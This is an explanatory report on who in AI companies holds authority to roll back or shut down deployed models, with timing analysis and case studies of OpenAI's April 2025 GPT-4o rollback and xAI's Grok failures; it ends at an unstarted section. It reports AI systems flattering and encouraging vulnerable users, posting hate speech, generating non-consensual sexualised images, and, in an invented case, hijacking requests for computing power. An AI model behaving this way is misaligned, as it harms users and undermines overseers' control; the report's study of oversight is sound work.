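# Senior oversight of AI safety and security, and the power to roll back AI systems

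## What rolling back an AI system involves and who can order it

Senior oversight of AI safety and security means that executives and directors monitor the risks created by their company's AI systems, both in development and on sale, and require changes when they find those risks too high. Much of this work is slow, such as setting budgets and policies and reviewing systems before release. But a system that passed its tests may still leak private data or help someone attack a computer network, and somebody then has to quickly withdraw it, restrict it or restore an older version. People disagree about how senior that person should be. Some argue that senior people act fastest because they don't need approval from anyone above them, while others argue that referring the decision up to them causes the delay.

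Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, can take a model back only because they usually sell access to it rather than copies of it. A model is a very large file of numbers produced by training. Customers' software sends requests over the internet to the developer's interface (an API) and gets answers back, so a change the developer makes can reach every customer at once. A developer that publishes the file gives up this control, since anyone can keep a copy.

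A rollback returns a running system to an earlier version or setting that its operators believe is safe. A pause stops training, testing or use, with the intention of resuming when stated conditions are met. A shutdown takes the system out of use without restoring an earlier version. Authority to stop is the recognised right to order any of these actions, not just recommend it.

### What a developer can change

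*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a paper for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, sorts the measures a developer can take after release into five categories. Its approach comes from cybersecurity, where teams prepare for break-ins they expect to happen eventually.

| Correction | What the developer does | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict users | Bars some people, or admits only those on a list | Block known abusers; keep the service running for emergency services alone |
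| Cap usage | Limits how much anyone can ask of the model | Fewer prompts per hour; a ceiling on the number of applications that use the model |
| Remove a capability or feature | Takes away something the model can do | Filter dangerous answers; shorten the text the model can keep in view; withdraw customers' option to train the model further |
| Restrict uses or tools | Narrows what the model is for | Ban high-stakes applications; cut off web browsing and calls to other software |
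| Shut down | Withdraws the model | Remove it from the market; cut power to its servers; delete it; forbid its return until an independent review |

Developers can combine these measures. In one of the paper's hypothetical cases, a company raises the number of prompts that customers may send per hour, which makes it practical to run the model continuously as an agent. Journalists then find such agents being used in a campaign to destabilise a small country. Without changing the model, the company rolls the limit back to its old level for everyone except safety-critical customers it had listed beforehand.

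The paper discusses reverting to an earlier model mostly as a stopgap for customers, and its table doesn't list it separately. If evidence appeared that someone had used a model to design a novel dangerous pathogen, for example, the developer might keep the current model for safety-critical users only and move everyone else to the previous generation until it had fixed the problem. A rollback needs an earlier version that there is good reason to trust, and O'Brien and colleagues warn that the earlier version may share the fault, in which case the developer has to withdraw several versions at once.

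Rollback is a routine response to ordinary faults. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined failures in Microsoft's generative AI services from June 2020 to February 2024. Engineers resolved 15.2% of the serious incidents by rollback and 7.6% by fixing code, which takes longer. Most of the failures were slow service or software that would not deploy, and 14.5% were faults in the model's output. The figures show that engineers can reverse a change quickly when they know which change caused the fault. They are weaker evidence that rollback would work for a model that has begun to behave dangerously for reasons nobody yet understands.

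Milder corrections can also go wrong. In *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, Goldman (2026) reported for Fortune that Anthropic reversed hidden limits on Claude Fable 5 after AI researchers and developers accused the company of "secret sabotage". Companies also withdraw models entirely. By 23 June 2026, Anthropic had suspended access to that model and to another, Claude Mythos 5, according to The Next Web's *Claude's latest wobble lands in a worse week* (2026).

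Since 2023, companies have included these measures in their own documents, but have said less about who may use them. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies with published safety policies in December 2025, nine of them with conditions for halting deployment plans and eight with conditions for halting development. Those conditions apply to models before release, so a company could meet every one of them without having decided how to withdraw a model that millions already use. Some companies also address models already in use. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a passage in which NVIDIA, the chip maker, mentions "rolling back a model to a previous version or discontinuing its availability" if serious misuse emerges. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) says only that the company "may" revoke accounts,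 offer different functions to different classes of user, or shut a system down fully until it has a more targeted response. The framework assigns "risk owners" to watch for incidents but does not name the post responsible for deciding on a shutdown.

*AI Security Priorities*, a mid-2026 review of the field, describes response practices as still "fragmented and sometimes improvised". Its recommendations include exercises that settle who has the authority to make decisions, and tools that automatically return a system to a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) known to be safe.

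### What customers lose

A company that builds a product on someone else's model tunes the product to that model's behavior, and a rollback changes the behavior without the company's consent. The best measurements of the effect come from planned retirements of old models, which are less disruptive than rollbacks. *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) searched the code-sharing site GitHub for changes that moved applications off models withdrawn by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. After correcting for false matches, it estimates that 82% of the moves came after the model had stopped working. The median move came 39 days after. In 94% of cases, programmers had written the model's name into the source code, so somebody had to edit and re-release the program before it would work again.

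These customers had been warned, usually at least two months ahead. Length of notice made a large difference. For three older Claude models with 60 to 76 days' notice, between 86% and 98% of the moves came after the closing date; for an OpenAI service that closed after a year's notice, 13% did. An emergency rollback gives no notice. A late move does not always mean that a product broke. Among genuine moves after the closing date, Kim's coders classed 40% as repairs to a live product and 45% as planned changes in which nobody mentioned a fault. The sample also covers only open-source code whose developers named the old model when they recorded the change.

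Unlike a retirement, a rollback lets customers' requests still get answers if the developer puts an earlier version behind the model's public name, but the model's behaviour may change. *AI Assurance* (2026) treats a prompt, the written instruction that a customer's software gives the model, as a specification of behaviour that a different model may follow differently. A single question from a user may pass through separate prompts for a safety check, working out what the user wants, rewriting the query, finding documents and laying out the answer, and someone has to test each prompt again. *Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025) describes an application called Tursio that failed in new ways as its makers moved it through successive GPT versions, until they built a standing set of tests for the next move. Both works are about moving to newer models. Moving back should be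 easier for customers who still have their old prompts, and harder for those who arrived after the new version did. Customers who trained the model further on their own data are worst placed, because that training does not carry over to a different base model. In Kim's data, they added a median of 693 lines of code, compared with six for applications that relied on prompts alone.

For this reason, O'Brien and colleagues want developers and customers to agree on a fallback before anything goes wrong. The fallback, which takes over when the model is unavailable, can be an older model, conventional software, or people doing the work by hand. Where lives depend on the service, they would have the contract require one. *SoK* (2026), a survey of AI in critical infrastructure, also lists manual operation and continuity of service among the things an incident plan must provide. Fallbacks also need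 monitoring, because they can hide failures. Kim found programs that suppressed the error they received when a model was no longer available, including a breed-recognition program that answered "Golden Retriever" every time.

### Four people and four roles

Stopping an AI system involves several powers that different people can hold, though discussions of who should be able to stop one often treat them as a single power. Suppose a company sells a customer-service model to banks, and after an update the model starts reading one caller's account details to another.

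The engineer who leads the release team has responsibility, because the update was her task and so is repairing it. The duty manager for operations has authority to stop, because the company allows him to restore last week's version without anyone else's signature. The chief executive has accountability, because she must explain the leak afterwards to the banks, the regulators and her own board, and she may lose her bonus or her post over it. The director who chairs the board's safety committee has oversight. He can demand the records, question the staff and require the company to change how it tests updates, but he does not run the service and would not normally order the rollback.

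Much depends on how the company matches responsibility, authority and accountability. If the release engineer had responsibility without authority, she could see the leak and know how to fix it, but could only send a message recommending the fix. If the duty manager could stop the service but never had to account for leaving it running, he would have little reason to examine it closely.

O'Brien and colleagues expressly left open who should hold the authority. They asked developers to settle three things, one of which is how much to automate. A filter has to block the design of a pathogen automatically, because by the time a person has read the text, the user has it too. Theft of the model's file is just as irreversible. But automatic rules cover only what somebody foresaw, so people also need the power to act when no rule has been triggered.

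Another question is how widely to share the authority to order a rollback. Any worker on Toyota's production lines can pull a cord to call a halt. In the trials of COVID-19 vaccines, either the company or an independent safety board could stop a trial after a participant fell ill. Restarting was harder, and AstraZeneca needed the consent of regulators in several countries to resume one of its trials. Some authority could also go to the cloud companies whose computers run the models, or to a supervisor outside the industry. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) proposes that national regulators be able to order emergency shutdowns across whole sectors.

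The last question is how binding to make the plan. A company that has committed internally to withdrawing a dangerous model may reconsider when the time comes, because the model is earning money. The paper's options range from rules built into the software, to voluntary commitments and penalties, to laws like those that already require nuclear and chemical plants to submit emergency or security plans.

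### The hours from first signal to safety

The first signal is the earliest observation, inside or outside the organisation, that could have prompted a stop, such as a customer's complaint that nobody reads until the next day. The time from that signal until the system is safe again has four intervals. Detection lasts until someone recognises the signal as a problem. Escalation lasts until the warning has been passed up to a person with authority to stop the system. Decision lasts until that person gives the order, and execution lasts until the system is safe. Chen and colleagues report that Microsoft's engineers divide incidents similarly, into detection, triage (finding the right team), diagnosis and mitigation.

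An invented example shows why the division matters. The first sign that the bank's model is leaking callers' details appears at eight in the morning. The company takes 2 hours to recognise it, 5 hours to pass the warning through two managers and the legal department to an executive, 12 hours to decide, much of it overnight, and 1 hour to restore the old version. The details keep leaking for those 20 hours, until four the next morning.

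Now suppose that senior management had approved in advance a stop for any confirmed disclosure of one customer's data to another. Staff can carry out this pre-authorised stop without asking. Escalation falls to 30 minutes, the time needed to find the duty manager, and decision to 15 minutes, in which he checks that the facts meet the written condition. Detection and execution are unchanged, so the total is 2 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 1 = 3.75 hours, and the leak ends at 11:45 the same morning. Restoring old versions twice as fast, with nothing else changed, would have saved 30 minutes out of 20 hours.

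How much harm this prevents depends on how the harm grows. If the model leaks at a steady rate, the pre-authorised stop avoids 81% of the leak. If the rate doubles every five hours, say because word spreads among fraudsters, total harm is proportional to 2^(T/5) − 1, where T is the number of hours the leak lasts. That gives 15 for the slow response and about 0.7 for the pre-authorised stop, which therefore avoids roughly 95% of the harm.

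Once escalation and decision are short, detection takes the longest, more than half of the 3.75 hours. AI services have a poor record on detection. Chen and colleagues found that customers or engineers reported 38.3% of Microsoft's generative AI incidents, against 13.7% in its other cloud services, where automatic monitors caught nearly all the rest. The generative AI incidents also took about 1.7 times as long to bring under control on average, and 11.0% of the alarms that monitors raised were false, about three times the rate elsewhere. At that rate, a developer that let every alarm trigger a shutdown would shut down needlessly about one time in nine. O'Brien and colleagues therefore suggest a low threshold for mild measures such as filtering answers and a high one for shutdown.

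The condition for a pre-authorised stop also has to be something staff can see early. In *The First 72 Hours After a Frontier-AI Incident*, an early-stage proposal put out for criticism, Xiyue (2026) observes that in the first six hours staff may have grounds to say only that something anomalous occurred, and proposes that they spend that time preserving evidence. If the written condition names a cause, such as "the model is deceiving its operators", nobody will be able to confirm it in time, whereas a night shift can check a symptom, such as a given share of wrong answers. Staff can stop the system and still keep the evidence if they save the logs and a copy of the faulty version.

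### The argument for placing the authority with seniors

The case for senior oversight starts from the claim that delay adds harm. This is almost true by definition when a fault keeps doing damage, but in some other situations a few hours' delay may do little harm or even help. If a dangerous design has already circulated, stopping the model does nothing about that copy, though it may prevent the next one. Security teams also sometimes leave an intruder undisturbed to learn who it is.

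The next premise is that a rollback loses a company revenue and users. O'Brien and colleagues list damage to reputation, lost income, customers leaving for competitors, and lawsuits where contracts do not allow for withdrawal. They also worry that a cautious firm will lose ground to a careless one. They point out that Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta its science model Galactica after three days, before other businesses had come to depend on either. Withdrawals after that point may cost far more. Kim's figures suggest that companies may lose fewer customers than executives fear. Only 8% of the moves whose destination Kim could identify went to a different provider, and breakage did not raise that share. But those customers had a recommended successor to move to, and withdrawing a model for dangerous behaviour might drive more customers away.

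The argument next holds that only senior people can accept a large loss on the company's behalf, and that only they can take engineers off other work, pay for refunds and bring in lawyers and press staff at short notice. Most of the argument depends on this premise. It is right about the size of the decision, since a shift manager who cost the firm a month's revenue on his own initiative could expect to lose his job, and so will hesitate. But senior people can accept the loss in advance. Companies often let junior staff commit them to losses within preset limits, and a written condition for stopping the system is one more such limit. Staff and money are harder to arrange in advance, but shortages of them tend to cause problems during the repair, after the model is already off.

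So either senior people must hold the authority to stop a system, or they must have delegated it in advance. One of the paper's invented cases shows delegated authority in use. At one in the morning, an instance of a model begins hijacking other users' requests to get more computing power. An automatic limit on unsatisfactory answers cuts off all but a few essential customers. By five, the security team has worked out that the requests still going astray amount to a hack. The chief executive and the chief information security officer are asleep, so the team's leader consults the written plan and shuts the model down without further authorisation, because the risk is high, the scale large and the cause unknown. In the other two cases, the harm happens at a more convenient hour, and the same kind of team escalates to the chief information security officer and calls an emergency meeting. The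 paper gives no rule for when a team should act alone and when it should escalate, beyond saying that each company should set thresholds and a chain of command for when its top people are unavailable.

There are three main objections to giving senior people the power to order a rollback. First, they are slow to reach, because they may be asleep, travelling or in meetings, and several layers of staff separate them from the person who saw the first signal. Second, they know less of the detail, and some of it is lost each time it is passed up, although they may know things the engineer does not, such as a similar complaint from another client or a legal duty to report. Third, the executive with the authority to accept the loss of revenue usually has targets that depend on that revenue, and O'Brien and colleagues expect developers to set the bar for withdrawal too high for this reason. However,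 an executive who will have to answer for the harm has a motive to stop early that a junior employee may lack.

Each objection would appear differently in the record of a real incident. If seniors were hard to reach, the escalation would be long. If they didn't know the details, they would spend the decision interval asking for more information while the system kept running. If commercial interest was to blame, they would have received the warning in good time, understood it, and left the system on. The cases from AI developers, the trading firm Knight Capital, Toyota and the banks test all three objections.

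## Chatbot updates withdrawn by OpenAI and xAI, 2025 and 2026

Companies that withdraw an AI system usually disclose when they acted but seldom who gave the order. OpenAI disclosed more than most about an update it withdrew in April 2025, which had made ChatGPT flatter its users. It published two accounts within a week, and reporters later interviewed more than 40 current and former employees. Elon Musk's AI company xAI makes the chatbot Grok and owns the social network X, where Grok answers users in public. xAI gave clock times for a failure in July 2025 and explained much less about another six months later.

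### How the GPT-4o update went wrong

The April update changed GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI's first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, reported that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. Most of the detail comes from the longer account OpenAI published on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

After a model's initial training, OpenAI trains it further on examples of ideal answers. The company then scores answers the model writes and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether the answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

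OpenAI has not published the weight it gives each signal, but invented numbers show how adding one can change what the model learns. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user feedback, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal makes up 90% of the total and user feedback the rest, the honest answer scores higher, at 0.77 to 0.63. If the main signal makes up only 60%, the flattering answer scores higher, at 0.72 to 0.68, and training pushes the model towards flattery.

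OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check. The update also changed how ChatGPT used its memory of a person's past conversations and added fresher data, and both may have contributed. Engineers had tested the changes one at a time, and each had looked like an improvement.

OpenAI trained GPT-4o on comparisons that ChatGPT showed to users millions of times a day, according to a Wall Street Journal report by Sam Schechner and colleagues (reposted in Low, 2025, *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*). People who worked on the model told the newspaper that some colleagues had warned that overusing this feedback could make it unsafe. Engineers kept using the feedback for later updates because the model did so well with users. One person who worked on it described the rise in daily use as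 a "wow" bump.

### The decision to release it

Before launch, the new version did well on OpenAI's offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions on subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality. It also did well in an A/B test, which compares the reactions of a small number of users who try the new version with those of everyone else. But OpenAI also asks experienced model designers to talk to each new model, which it calls a "vibe check", and some of them said that this one felt slightly off. OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear.

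OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report a more specific warning in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation. The Model Behavior team, which looks after ChatGPT's tone, found the candidate version, known to staff as HH, too eager to prolong conversations and praise the user. According to three employees, the team created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if that discussion never entered the formal review. The people making the decision might then have heard that the model felt odd without hearing why.

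OpenAI said it had to choose whether to hold back the update over "the subjective flags of the expert testers", despite its good test results. It went ahead because the users who tried the update had liked it, and a week after the release it called this "the wrong call". Neither of OpenAI's accounts names who made the decision or mentions its board's safety and security committee. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, was overseeing the update. They add that by then the share of people returning to the chatbot daily or weekly had become an important measure of success, and four employees told them that people who tried HH were more likely to come back daily. Sam Altman, the chief executive, announced the release on X and praised the model's improved personality. Nobody has reported whether he knew of the testers' doubts.

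The testers' doubts were a first signal, and OpenAI had them before it released the update to everyone. The release went ahead because somebody with authority gave more weight to the usage figures. A faster way to escalate the warning would have helped only if the warning had lost detail before reaching that person.

### The weekend and the rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday 25 April, but has not published the clock times. Complaints started straight away. One user, mocking the new tone, asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the chatbot replied that it had potential. Nolan (2025) reported a more worrying example in the Fortune article *Sam Altman says OpenAI will fix ChatGPT’s ‘annoying’ new personality*. A user claimed to feel like both a god and a prophet, and the chatbot replied with enthusiastic encouragement.

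OpenAI staff spent two days watching early usage and feedback. By Sunday 27 April, the company had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. That day, Altman wrote on X that the last couple of updates had made GPT-4o "too sycophant-y and annoying", according to Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* (2025).

Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. This is quick because it involves no retraining, but its effect is limited for the same reason. The Decoder (2025) reports a comment by Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, that flattery learned in training is stored in the weights, the numbers that make up the model, and that instructions cannot simply turn it off. OpenAI claimed only that the new prompt reduced much of the harm.

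The full rollback began on Monday 28 April and took around 24 hours, because engineers wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults. On Tuesday, Altman announced that the rollback was complete for free users and that he hoped paying users would follow later that day. All users had the older model by late Tuesday, according to Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo*.

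HH was therefore the default for about four days after Friday, and the interim fix arrived after roughly two and a half. Restoring the old version took about one of those days. This is much longer than the hour in the invented example of the bank's model, but probably more realistic for a service with hundreds of millions of users. A company that needs a day to roll back a model has more reason to decide early. But OpenAI could hardly have written a useful condition for a pre-authorised stop, because it had no measure of sycophancy. The best available trigger would have been the number of complaints.

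The restored version, which OpenAI had released in late March and staff called GG, was also faulty. Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that Altman's remark about "the last couple of" updates covered GG too. OpenAI described GG as having "more balanced responses", which was presumably true compared with HH. O'Brien and colleagues warned about this problem, where an earlier version shares the fault. OpenAI could have gone back further, but it did not want to lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

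An earlier warning came in March, when Altman and other leaders received puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Altman forwarded the emails to a few lieutenants and asked them to look into it. If these emails count as the first signal, OpenAI took about a month or more to detect the problem, even though the warning started with its top leaders, where escalation should have been quickest. At the time, OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and were not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress.

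The harm may have been serious. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who were hospitalized and three who died. These cases extend well beyond the four days HH was in use, and reporters cannot tell from them how many of the people would have fallen ill anyway. OpenAI and some doctors consider the causal role of chatbots unsettled.

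### New launch rules and an old model

In its 2 May account, OpenAI promised to explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch. Hallucination (inventing facts), deception, unreliability and personality problems could now block a release, as safety failures already could. OpenAI committed to stopping a launch based on indirect measurements or testers' impressions, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". It also said it would add sycophancy tests to the release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch. Since it had not announced the April update in advance, it promised to announce even subtle changes from then on, along with their known limitations.

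If OpenAI had applied these rules in April, the testers' unease could have been enough to stop HH. But the rules do not name a person or post with the power to block a release, so the same managers could presumably still overrule the testers after a more formal discussion. The rules also deal almost entirely with the period before release. OpenAI did not say what would trigger a rollback next time, or who could order one at the weekend without approval.

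The commercial pressure continued. In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5, which flattered users less, and tried to retire GPT-4o, according to The Decoder. Users protested that the new model was cold, and Altman restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. In October, Turley declared a "Code Orange" over competition and told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users. He linked to a memo that set a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. In December, a memo from Altman called for "better use of user signals". An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Wall Street Journal that the company balances user feedback with expert review and extensive testing, and OpenAI said it had adjusted its training so that feedback could not become too powerful again.

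The newspaper also reported that executives that month overruled employees who wanted to delay GPT-5.2 to improve it. Nobody has reported that those employees raised a safety objection, so this is weak evidence that OpenAI broke its new launch rules. OpenAI finally withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. Officials said in internal meetings that its potential for harm was difficult to contain, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by To Vima. By then, only 0.1% of ChatGPT users were still choosing it each day, so the withdrawal affected far fewer people than it would have a year earlier.

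### Grok's posts of July 2025

Grok has an account on X, and anyone can summon it by typing its name in a post. On 8 July 2025, it posted antisemitic remarks and praise for Hitler, and at one point called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reported xAI's explanation, which gives the times.

At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, an update to software that feeds instructions to Grok added old instructions that xAI had meant to abandon. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Others told it to match the tone and context of the post it was answering and to keep its reply engaging. When somebody posted hate speech, these instructions led Grok to join in. xAI said that the underlying language model had not changed and that other services using the model were unaffected.

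Staff noticed the posts on the morning of 8 July and began investigating. xAI disabled Grok's replies on X at about 3:13 p.m., just over 16 hours after the update, citing "increased abusive usage" (xAI, 2025). In this report's terms, this was a pause of a single product. The company later deleted the instructions, retested the system on simulations of the posts that had triggered the problem, and added monitoring and new pre-release checks. It also promised to publish Grok's system prompt.

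xAI wrote only that "we" disabled Grok, so the rank of the person who gave the order remains unknown. The company has not said when on the morning of 8 July its staff first saw the posts. Even if they saw them just before noon, Grok stayed on for another three hours, and it could have been many more. xAI ran experiments to find out which instructions were to blame, and it did not make clear whether these began before the pause. Staff could have paused Grok first and looked for the cause afterwards, since they needed no diagnosis to see that the posts were unacceptable.

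xAI's public explanation also changed during the week. By 1:08 a.m. UTC on 9 July, about three hours after the pause, Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025) had reported a statement that xAI had acted "to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X". Musk then wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". His explanation fits the instruction to match the tone of other posts, but Engadget noted that some replies contained Nazi references without any prompting. At the end of the week, xAI gave its full explanation, which identified the old instructions as the cause.

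Musk had told users on 4 July that Grok had improved significantly and that they should notice a difference. TIME, in *Elon Musk’s AI Company Apologizes Over Chatbot Grok’s ‘Horrific’ Antisemitic Posts* (2025), attributes the offending instructions to that update, but xAI dates them to the night of 7 July. No outsider has seen the company's logs, so the 16-hour figure rests on xAI's word alone. TIME also reports that Grok had earlier raised "white genocide" in South Africa repeatedly in answer to unrelated questions, and that this was blamed on a rogue employee. Under both explanations, someone could change Grok's instructions for every user on X without an adequate check.

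### Grok's images of real people, winter 2025–26

The second failure at xAI involved a feature it had introduced on purpose. In December 2025, the company built its image-editing tools into X, so that anyone with an account could ask Grok to alter a photograph and Grok would post the result publicly. Late that month, users began asking Grok to undress women in other people's photographs. Gold reported for CNN, in *Elon Musk’s xAI under fire for failing to rein in ‘digital undressing’*, that some early requests came from adult performers advertising themselves, according to the content-analysis company Copyleaks. Requests to undress women who had not consented followed almost immediately.

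On 31 December, Musk shared an image that Grok had made of him in a bikini. In *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, written for the New York Times, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) found that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images over the next nine days, up from 311,762 in the nine days before. They ran 525,000 of the images through two AI models, one to find pictures of women and the other to classify them as sexual or not, and checked a selection by hand. They conservatively estimated that at least 41% of the posts, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

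The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated the total at just over three million, based on a random sample of 20,000 images posted between 29 December and 8 January. Its count included men and children as well as women. The sample contained 101 sexualised images of children, which the group scaled up to about 23,000. Musk sued the group in 2023 over its research on X, and a court dismissed the case, though an appeal was pending in January. The New York Times figure gives some reason to doubt that the group exaggerated. Neither estimate separates images of people who had consented from images of people who had not.

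X and xAI responded in steps.

| Date | Measure | What stayed possible |
|---|---|---|
| 3 January 2026 | X's safety account says it removes illegal content and suspends the users responsible | Everyone could still generate the images |
| 8 January | Only paying subscribers can create or edit images through Grok on X | Subscribers could continue, and the separate Grok app stayed open to all |
| 14 January | X stops Grok's account from editing real people into revealing clothing, for subscribers too, and announces a wider block in places where such images are illegal | Grok's app and website still made sexual images in private, and its account on X still produced leotards and one-piece swimsuits |

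The 3 January statement came after nearly a week of complaints and offered no change to Grok itself, according to Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026). Two days earlier, an xAI employee had replied to a complaint on X, saying that the team was looking into tightening the safeguards. Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) described the subscription rule. Nolan's *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation* (2026) reported that the rule cut the number of images significantly, but that lawmakers and victims called it "insulting" and "not effective". Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) covered the 14 January block, and TechSpot (2026) noted reports that users could easily get round it.

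By 5 January, India's information technology ministry had ordered X to review Grok's design and governance, Malaysia's communications regulator was investigating, and the British regulator Ofcom said it had made urgent contact with Musk's companies. The European Commission said on 5 January that it was looking into the matter very seriously, and it opened a formal investigation later that month. Channels TV (2026) reported that the 14 January announcement came after California's attorney general had begun an investigation and several countries had blocked Grok or started their own inquiries. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford University, told PBS that the company seemed to be adding safeguards gradually, in response to regulators and the public.

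### xAI's safety staff and its owner

xAI's AI safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, according to two people who spoke to Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, in *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation. Rival companies had dozens in similar teams. However, the job of the xAI team was to prevent major harms, such as users building cyberweapons, so a larger one might not have dealt with bikini pictures. X had its own safety teams, and these repeatedly warned managers that the AI tools could produce illegal sexual images of children or celebrities. They also struggled to work out which team at xAI to contact. Gold's sources add that X's safety staff had little or no oversight of what Grok posted.

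Three senior people responsible for product safety, AI safety and model behaviour publicly announced in early December that they were leaving. Gold names all three. The information about the team's size and the warnings comes from unnamed sources, but two newsrooms gathered similar accounts. X had also laid off half of an engineering team that worked partly on trust and safety, according to a November report in The Information that Gold cites.

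The warnings had been available for months. A person who worked on Grok's image generator told the Washington Post that requests to undress people were common from the spring of 2025, and estimated that Grok complied about 90% of the time. In June 2025, a post on X about the practice drew more than 27 million views. X's staff therefore had information about the problem, but they had no known contact at xAI to send it to and, as far as anyone has reported, no power to turn the feature off themselves.

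Musk was closely involved with Grok. Two people told Siddiqui and colleagues that he had pressed staff to increase the time users spent with it, which xAI measured in "user active seconds". One of Gold's sources said Musk had long been unhappy about "over-censoring" and had complained about restrictions on the image generator at a meeting shortly before the surge. Ashley St. Clair, a writer whose photographs Grok had altered, said Musk could stop the abuse single-handedly and had refused. She was in a custody dispute with him, which is a reason to treat her account of his motives with care.

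xAI answered press inquiries with an automatic message reading "Legacy Media Lies", and it did not respond to detailed questions from the Washington Post. Musk and X made a fuller case in public posts. Musk said that anyone using Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone uploading it, which places responsibility on the user. He was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok", he wrote, and Grok's operating principle was to obey the law of each country or state. If users manipulated it into doing something unexpected, "we fix the bug immediately". X declared zero tolerance for child sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity, and xAI later advertised new safety posts.

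Musk's statement about naked images does not answer the complaint, since most of the images showed women in bikinis or underwear, and the child images in the sample included children in sexual positions or revealing clothing. His promise of an immediate fix is also hard to reconcile with the dates. The technical problem is a stronger defence of the delay. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told CNN that companies can build filters to detect children in images, but that these slow the service, need more computing power and sometimes block harmless requests. Pfefferkorn made a similar point about how inventive users are. These difficulties explain why a good filter took time, but not why xAI left the feature on while building one, given that it had disabled Grok's replies within a day in July.

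### Where the hours went

The delays came at different points in the three cases. The table gives a range where the company published only the part of the day or a vague date.

| Interval | GPT-4o, April 2025 | Grok's posts, July 2025 | Grok's images, 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | About two days from the first complaints to OpenAI's conclusion on Sunday | 1 to 13 hours from the update to the first sighting by staff | About four days from the first complaints to an employee's reply on 1 January |
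| Escalation | No published time; Altman commented publicly on Sunday | No published time | Two days at most after that reply, since Musk commented on 3 January |
| Decision | Prompt change decided by Sunday night; rollback started on Monday | 3 to 15 hours, including any escalation and the pause itself | Five days from Musk's comment to the first limit, 11 to the wider block |
| Execution | About 24 hours for the full rollback | No separate time | No separate time; gaps remained after 14 January |

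The detection times depend on which event counts as the first signal. Counting from the March emails, the testers' objections to HH or the June post about Grok would make detection much longer in the first and third cases. Some of the delay would also count as decision time, because people with authority had heard a version of the warning and carried on.

Altman was clearly reachable during the April weekend and knew of the fault by Sunday, and OpenAI changed the prompt that night. This is consistent with the claim that a senior person can speed up a response. But no one has reported that he ordered the change, and staff may have prepared it before he wrote anything. Altman certainly did restore GPT-4o for subscribers himself in August, after users complained about losing it. His rank made that reversal quick too, and it put a model with a known problem back into use.

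Nobody knows who paused Grok in July or whether Musk had to agree, so that case is not evidence about rank. It does show that xAI could stop the bot on X in an afternoon. January is therefore the more informative case, since the owner and the bot were the same. Musk knew about the images by 3 January at the latest and had the authority to stop them, but he let them continue for another five days. The New York Times estimate implies that Grok posted an average of about 200,000 sexualised images of women a day, or roughly a million over those five days, though the true number could be higher or lower because the daily rate varied.

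xAI probably responded differently in July and January for commercial reasons. Nobody at xAI defended the July instructions, and pausing one bot for a few days cost little. The image feature, however, was bringing in users. Grok's average daily downloads were 72% higher from 1 to 19 January than on the same days in December, according to the market research firm Sensor Tower, and Musk boasted of its rank in the app stores while criticism mounted. This fits the objection that executives who profit from a system will understand a warning and still leave the system on. The commercial explanation is an inference, because no source has reported that Musk ordered xAI either to keep the feature or to restrict it, and he may have eventually approved the block himself.

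Outside pressure seems the more likely cause of the block. X applied the wider part of it only in jurisdictions where such images are illegal, and users in the United States could still make them in the Grok app when the Washington Post checked afterwards.

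## Warnings inside OpenAI before the Hugging Face breach of July 2026

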